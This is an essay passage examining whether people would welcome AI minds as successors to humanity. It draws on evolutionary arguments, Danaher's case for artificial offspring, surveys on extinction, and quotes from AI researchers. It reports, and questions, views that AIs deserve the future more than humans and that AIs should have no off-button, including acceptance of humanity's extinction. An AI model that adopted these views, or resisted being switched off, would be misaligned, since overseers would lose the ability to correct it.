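Someone with only sexual desire doesn't care who lives on Earth after they die. A machine might attract them as a lover. According to The New Atlantis, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that people would prefer virtual sex by 2019. Even if he had been right, virtual sex would only have reduced accidental pregnancies, without making people want machines as heirs.

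A person who wanted to spread their genes would gain nothing from a successor mind itself, but might be very keen on AI for other reasons. Machines that could grow embryos and raise the children would let one man have a million sons. He would support the development of these machines until they competed with his sons for land and energy.

The desire to care for a child who is present is more promising for Hanson's argument, because people can feel it towards almost anything with the right face and cry. In *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, the android Data builds a daughter called Lal, and viewers feel for them both when scientists try to take her away. If people have only drives of this kind and no goal of leaving descendants, they inherited no objection to an artificial child.

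But the same drive counts against the larger claim, because we feel it only toward those we meet. Nobody now alive will meet a successor mind in 2300, and a mind cleverer than any human would need little care. Parents already love their children, and a mother with only this drive would judge every AI by whether it was good for her son. She would turn against one that threatened him, however much human culture it had inherited. So if evolution gave us only drives, most people should be indifferent to distant successors of any kind, and protective of actual children against all of them.

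Couples who long for a child want one they can raise. A successor mind that governed the world from a data centre would not satisfy that desire, but a robot that began as a baby and grew up in their house might satisfy it for some. Most would probably treat the robot as a second choice, as couples at fertility clinics treat adoption. The robot would also have to learn slowly and depend on them for years, which is the opposite of what people expect from advanced AI.

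For people who want their family line to continue, the appeal of an AI successor depends largely on whom they accept as an heir. Some Japanese merchants passed over their own sons for an abler outsider, which is the best precedent for choosing a machine over a child. If what matters to a family is that its firm prospers and somebody tends its graves, an AI might do both more reliably than a grandson. But the outsider took the family's name and joined its household. An AI that a company trains on text from all over the world belongs to no particular household, so it can't continue that family's line as an adopted heir did.

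Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, makes the strongest case that machines could serve the remaining desire, the perpetuation desire. He starts from another of Scheffler's thought experiments, in which you will live a full life but a catastrophe will destroy humanity thirty days after you die. Scheffler thinks this knowledge would make much of what you do seem pointless. You would have little reason to look for a cure for cancer or write a great novel if nobody would be there to benefit. Danaher infers that our lives get some of their meaning from those who come after us, and argues that these successors needn't be human as long as they see the world much as we do and care about similar things.

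Danaher then argues that artificial offspring might serve this purpose better than children, because designers could make them less prone to disease and so more likely to last. His argument is about the meaning of our own lives, not the happiness of the offspring, and he says it won't move readers who don't share Scheffler's reactions. He also doesn't claim that we have an overriding duty to create artificial offspring.

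His own examples show that the substitution is imperfect. Machines that never fell ill would have no use for a cure for cancer. They might read the novel, but a story about growing old could mean little to them if they didn't age.

The argument also supports having artificial offspring as well as human ones more strongly than having them instead. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of lasting another thousand years and artificial offspring have a 90% chance. If the two chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them lasts is

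1 − (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.98

Replacing humanity would reduce this to 0.9. The chances are not really independent, since machines might destroy us or fail without us. But the first risk is a reason to be careful about building them, and the second is a reason to keep having children.

Danaher is concerned with a legacy that everybody shares. But a woman with the legacy drive that Aarssen and Altman describe wants to leave something of *herself*, and an ordinary AI would contain very little of her. If she has published a million words and a company trains a model on ten trillion, her share of the training text is one ten-millionth. Her average genetic share in a descendant halves with each generation, so it takes about 23 generations, or some seven hundred years, to become that small. A few writers will influence a model out of proportion to their word count, but most people would leave a clearer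 trace in a grandchild.

A machine built from her own letters, recordings and memories would serve her much better. It could carry on her opinions and her jokes, and might finish her last book, which most children would not do. If this were her only desire, such a machine could be a better successor than a child. But she would need only one, and wanting it would give her no reason to want other machines to take over the rest of the world.

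## What people say and feel about being succeeded by machines

Some people who work on AI say they would welcome machines as humanity's successors, and a few have given this as a reason not to have children. These remarks are the most direct evidence that anyone prefers a machine successor to a human descendant. Most of them were reported by journalists and critics, who repeated them because they were startling.

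### Remarks from people in AI

The host of the Silicon Valley dinner who looked forward to uploading in place of biological reproduction is anonymous, and Spinney reports a paraphrase of his words by a European AI researcher who was there. Like Minsky, the host hoped to go on living, which is different from wanting an heir.

*Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) describes how the investor Peter Thiel hesitated when a New York Times columnist asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure. *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity* (Wright, 2026) places the exchange in a tradition that goes back to Moravec. But Thiel then said yes, and added that he wanted people to be able to change their whole bodies and that he would rather keep his own than become a computer program. Torres also mentions that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed up to have his brain preserved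 for uploading. Both men seem to want longer lives for themselves, which tells us little about who they want to succeed them.

Other people do mean replacement. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who interviews AI researchers off the record, described two of them to the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026. One, at a conference, worried that "the monkeys", meaning people, would still be in charge after superintelligence arrived. He thought the AIs would deserve the future more. The other told Sun he was much more interested in what AIs would do with each other a thousand years from now than in what would happen to humans next year.

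Richard Sutton, who shared computing's Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from rewards, calls AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe and says we should embrace it with courage and pride (Sutton 2026, *The future of AI*). In *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a four-step argument for expecting succession. First, nobody speaks for humanity as a whole, so nobody can make everyone stop developing AI. Second, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works. Third, they won't stop at the human level. Fourth, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Even if all four steps are right, they don't give us a reason to want successors.

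Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes at length a Wall Street Journal essay that gives Sutton's reasons for accepting machine successors. Sutton compares AIs to children and asks whether a parent would want a button to turn a child off for doing the wrong thing. When asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he answered that there was nothing sacred about human DNA, and that it would be OK if people really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be.

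He sounds like a parent when he objects to the button, but not when he accepts extinction. If the goal is the best possible universe, a brilliant alien species would do as well as anything people built. Most parents, by contrast, would not swap their daughter for a neighbour's cleverer one. Sun's first researcher also ranked AIs above people because of their intelligence. These remarks show that some people would hand the world to whoever is cleverest or most interesting, which is different from wanting to live on through descendants.

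Nobody has counted how many people in AI hold such views. Sun doubts that they are common in the leading laboratories. The essay calls them a niche position with influential believers. *Why I am not a successionist*, by contrast, gives its author's impression that a large fraction of people working on AI safety would endorse replacement by a good enough AI. In June 2025, the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella held a symposium on the subject in San Francisco. He says researchers from all the top Western labs came, but their attendance doesn't show that they hold these views.

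These estimates also depend on who is counted. Torres includes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said he would sacrifice humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that cared about each other and enjoyed themselves. But Yudkowsky has spent years campaigning against building superintelligence, because he expects it to kill everyone and put nothing worthwhile in our place. Being willing to accept a good successor as a last resort doesn't imply preferring it to grandchildren.

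### Researchers who refuse to have a "bio baby"

The virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, who works at Microsoft, has met people who did connect the two. In a 2025 interview with Vox, he described young AI scientists who said they would never have a "bio baby" because it would attach them to the biological world, when it was more important to be committed to the AI of the future. On this view, having human babies is unethical. In the essay that Slashdot quotes, Lanier says he often hears AI researchers mention a "mind virus" that makes people favour humans over AI.

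Although the scientists in this story say they prefer successor minds, they evidently believe that the desire to care for a child who is present would overcome that preference. If they thought their commitment to AI could survive fatherhood, they could have a child and carry on as before. They seem to expect the change that happened to some of the mothers in the Paris charity hospital, who were less likely to abandon a baby after feeding it for eight days.

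Jaron Lanier told UnHerd that the wish to create life in a computer tends to occur in men who don't yet have children. But some fathers also welcome machine successors, including Robin Hanson and Larry Page, a founder of Google. Page had two children when he argued, as Max Tegmark recalls in *Life 3.0* (2017), that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Men who don't yet have children are also younger, so age might explain the pattern Lanier describes. We could learn more by asking the same researchers before and after they became parents, but nobody seems to have done so.

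Lanier is not neutral either. In The Gray Area's *Will AI become God?* (2025), he argues that AI is a form of collaboration between people and not a new entity, so he has reason to remember the silliest things AI enthusiasts say. He also had a more ordinary explanation for one of the young scientists, whose partner wanted a child. Lanier suspected that the man was putting it off, as young men have always done. If so, devotion to future AI was a convenient excuse, and without it he might have found another.

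### What pollsters and researchers have asked

No one seems to have published a survey of a representative sample, either of the public or of AI researchers, on whether they would rather have machines or human descendants succeed them. Pollsters have mostly asked people how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, or how much it worries them.

In the largest survey of experts, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. When asked for the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, the median answer was 5%. These answers are forecasts, so they don't show whether the researchers would be delighted or horrified by that outcome. Another question asked how good or bad the long-run effects of advanced AI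 would be, but it gave human extinction as an example of "extremely bad", so Sutton could hardly have used it to express his view of succession.

Polls of the public have a similar gap. In April 2023, YouGov asked more than 20,000 American adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race on Earth. About 46% were very or somewhat concerned, and 40% were not very or not at all concerned. Some of the 40% might have been untroubled by extinction, but most probably thought it was unlikely.

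*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2025), by Jacy Reese Anthis, Janet Pauketat and colleagues, comes a little closer to the question with surveys of national samples of Americans. In 2023, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans and 69% supported a ban on sentient AI, meaning AI that can feel. A person who wanted artificial successors should oppose both bans. But people may support them for other reasons, such as jobs, crime or a general dislike of technology companies, and respondents tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire proposes. In the same survey, 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, so some Americans apparently favour protecting artificial minds without wanting anyone to build them.

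The word "extinction" is also ambiguous. Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species dies out, from final extinction, in which it dies out and leaves no successors. Some AI enthusiasts count successor minds as part of humanity, so they can sincerely say they oppose extinction while accepting the end of *Homo sapiens*. A pollster who doesn't specify which kind is meant can't distinguish these enthusiasts from people who want our species to survive.

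People may also object to extinction for different reasons. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, sets out three positions. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only to the extent that it happens in a bad way, such as billions of people dying in pain. On further-loss views, the absence of future people is an additional loss. Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if we were gone. Only the second position gives someone a reason to mind if humanity ended peacefully and by choice, as it would in Derek Shiller's proposal.

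In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested how far ordinary people hold the second position. They asked British adults to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Nearly everybody ranked them in that order, from best to worst. They then asked which difference was bigger, the one between no catastrophe and 80% or the one between 80% and 100%. Only about 23% chose the difference between 80% and 100%. The rest seem to have been thinking mainly of the number of deaths, since the difference they chose is four times as many people.

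In another version, the catastrophe killed nobody but left either 80% or 100% of people unable to have children. About 47% thought the second difference was bigger, so twice as many people treated the end of humanity as a special loss when the catastrophe involved no deaths.

This version also helps to separate concern for humanity from concern for one's own line, although Schubert and colleagues did not design it for that. If the catastrophe strikes at random, a participant who doesn't have children yet has an 80% chance of losing the ability to have them in the first disaster and a 100% chance in the second. The first step adds 80 percentage points to the risk that their line will end, and the second adds only 20. Anyone who cared only about having their own descendants should say that the first step is much worse. The 47% must also have cared about something else, most likely that people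 would continue to exist.

The other 53% may have been thinking of all the couples who would be disappointed, since the first step disappoints four times as many of them as the second. We can't infer that they cared only about their own lines. The participants were also answering an odd question online, with nothing at stake, and none of the outcomes included a successor. In a further version, participants read that humanity would have a very long and far happier future if it survived, and about 77% said that extinction was uniquely bad. People evidently care how good the future is, but we can't tell from their answers whether they would value a happy future full of machines.

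### If no more children were born

Scheffler's thought experiment about universal infertility, in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), resembles the second version of that survey. Scheffler took it from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no baby has been born for 25 years. He thinks most of us in that world would lose much of our interest in work, politics and even private pleasures.

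Even a woman who had chosen not to have children, and had never regretted it, would probably be troubled to learn that no more people would be born. Scheffler finds it striking that we live fairly calmly with the knowledge that everyone now alive will die, but would be shaken to learn that no one would come after us. He concludes that in some ways the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival.

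Other philosophers questioned this in replies printed in the same book. Harry Frankfurt pointed out that many things would keep their value for the last generation, including music, friendship and relief from pain. Susan Wolf suggested that people might recover from the shock and find that looking after one another gave them enough reason to go on. Scheffler was predicting how people would feel, and his main evidence was a novel and his readers' agreement with his prediction.

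There is also a selfish reason to dread an infertile world. The youngest people would eventually be 80, with nobody to grow food or staff the hospitals. A childless woman might be thinking of that more than of the loss of humanity's future. We could separate the two concerns by asking her to imagine that robots with no feelings will keep everyone fed and nursed to the end. If she is still dismayed, practical worries can't be the whole explanation. We could then ask her to imagine that the robots are conscious, love music and will outlive us. John Danaher's case for artificial offspring implies that this should console her. Nobody seems to have surveyed people on these questions, although a survey would be cheap.

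In James's novel, people who can't have babies christen kittens and push dolls around in prams. She evidently thought that if there were no children, people would direct their desire to care for a child at something else.

### Loving dogs, robots and chatbots

For *Patterns of Brain Activation when Mothers View Their Own Child and Dog* (2014), Luke Stoeckel and colleagues scanned the brains of 14 mothers as they looked at pictures of their own child and their own dog. Both sets of pictures produced similar activity in several regions involved in emotion and reward, and the mothers found them about equally pleasant. But a midbrain region important for reward and attachment responded to the child and not to the dog. Because the study included so few women, this difference is less certain than the similarities.

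In 2023 the South Korean retailer Gmarket sold more strollers for pets than for babies. This could mean that dogs are replacing children, as people often conclude from such figures, or equally that Koreans had stopped having children for other reasons and some of them then bought a dog. We can't tell which from stroller sales, because they don't show whether the owners would have had a child if they hadn't had a dog.

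People also become attached to machines. After Sony stopped repairing its first robot dogs, a Buddhist temple in Isumi, Japan, held funerals for hundreds of them. In *Investigations on Empathy Towards Humans and Robots Using fMRI* (2014), Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues scanned 14 people as they watched videos of a person or a toy robot dinosaur being treated affectionately or mistreated. Viewers' brains responded much the same way to affection toward either, but more strongly to mistreatment of the person. Like infant faces, a machine with the right cues can trigger part of the caring response people have toward their own children.

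A chatbot doesn't need a face for people to become attached to it. In 2023 many users of Replika, a companion app, described something like bereavement when the company changed how their companions behaved. Ray Djufril and colleagues (2025), in *Love, marriage, pregnancy*, studied 29 people who had romantic relationships with Replika chatbots. Some had married their chatbot in role play. A machine had taken the place of a partner for these people, at least for a time, but some still imagined a pregnancy or children with it. The study was small and its participants were devoted users, so it doesn't show what most people would do.

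A reader of *Alignment and succession* takes that attachment further, imagining someone who gets to know a future AI so well that they prefer it to themselves or any children they might have, and let it continue as their descendant. This is closer to ordinary love than Sutton's hopes for the universe, because it concerns a particular AI that the person knows. But the person is invented, and the only children the AI replaces are hypothetical. A parent making the same choice would have to love the AI more than a child they had raised.

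The closest thing to an experiment on whether a machine can replace a baby is *Efficacy of infant simulator programmes to prevent teenage pregnancy*, by Sally Brinkman and colleagues (2016). The researchers randomly assigned 57 schools in Western Australia to ordinary health education or to a programme that included looking after a robotic doll for a weekend. The doll cried day and night until the girl worked out whether to feed, change or rock it. The organisers hoped this would put girls off having a baby. By the age of 20, 8% of the girls in the doll programme had given birth, compared with 4% of the others.

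That is poor evidence that the doll made them want a baby. They also had more abortions (9% against 6%), so many of the extra pregnancies were unwanted. Many eligible girls didn't take part, so the two groups may have differed from the start. But the doll doesn't seem to have satisfied a wish for a child. A robot that someone loved and brought up for years might have a different effect from a doll designed to be exhausting. No study has followed people with robot or chatbot companions long enough to find out whether they have fewer children than similar people without them.
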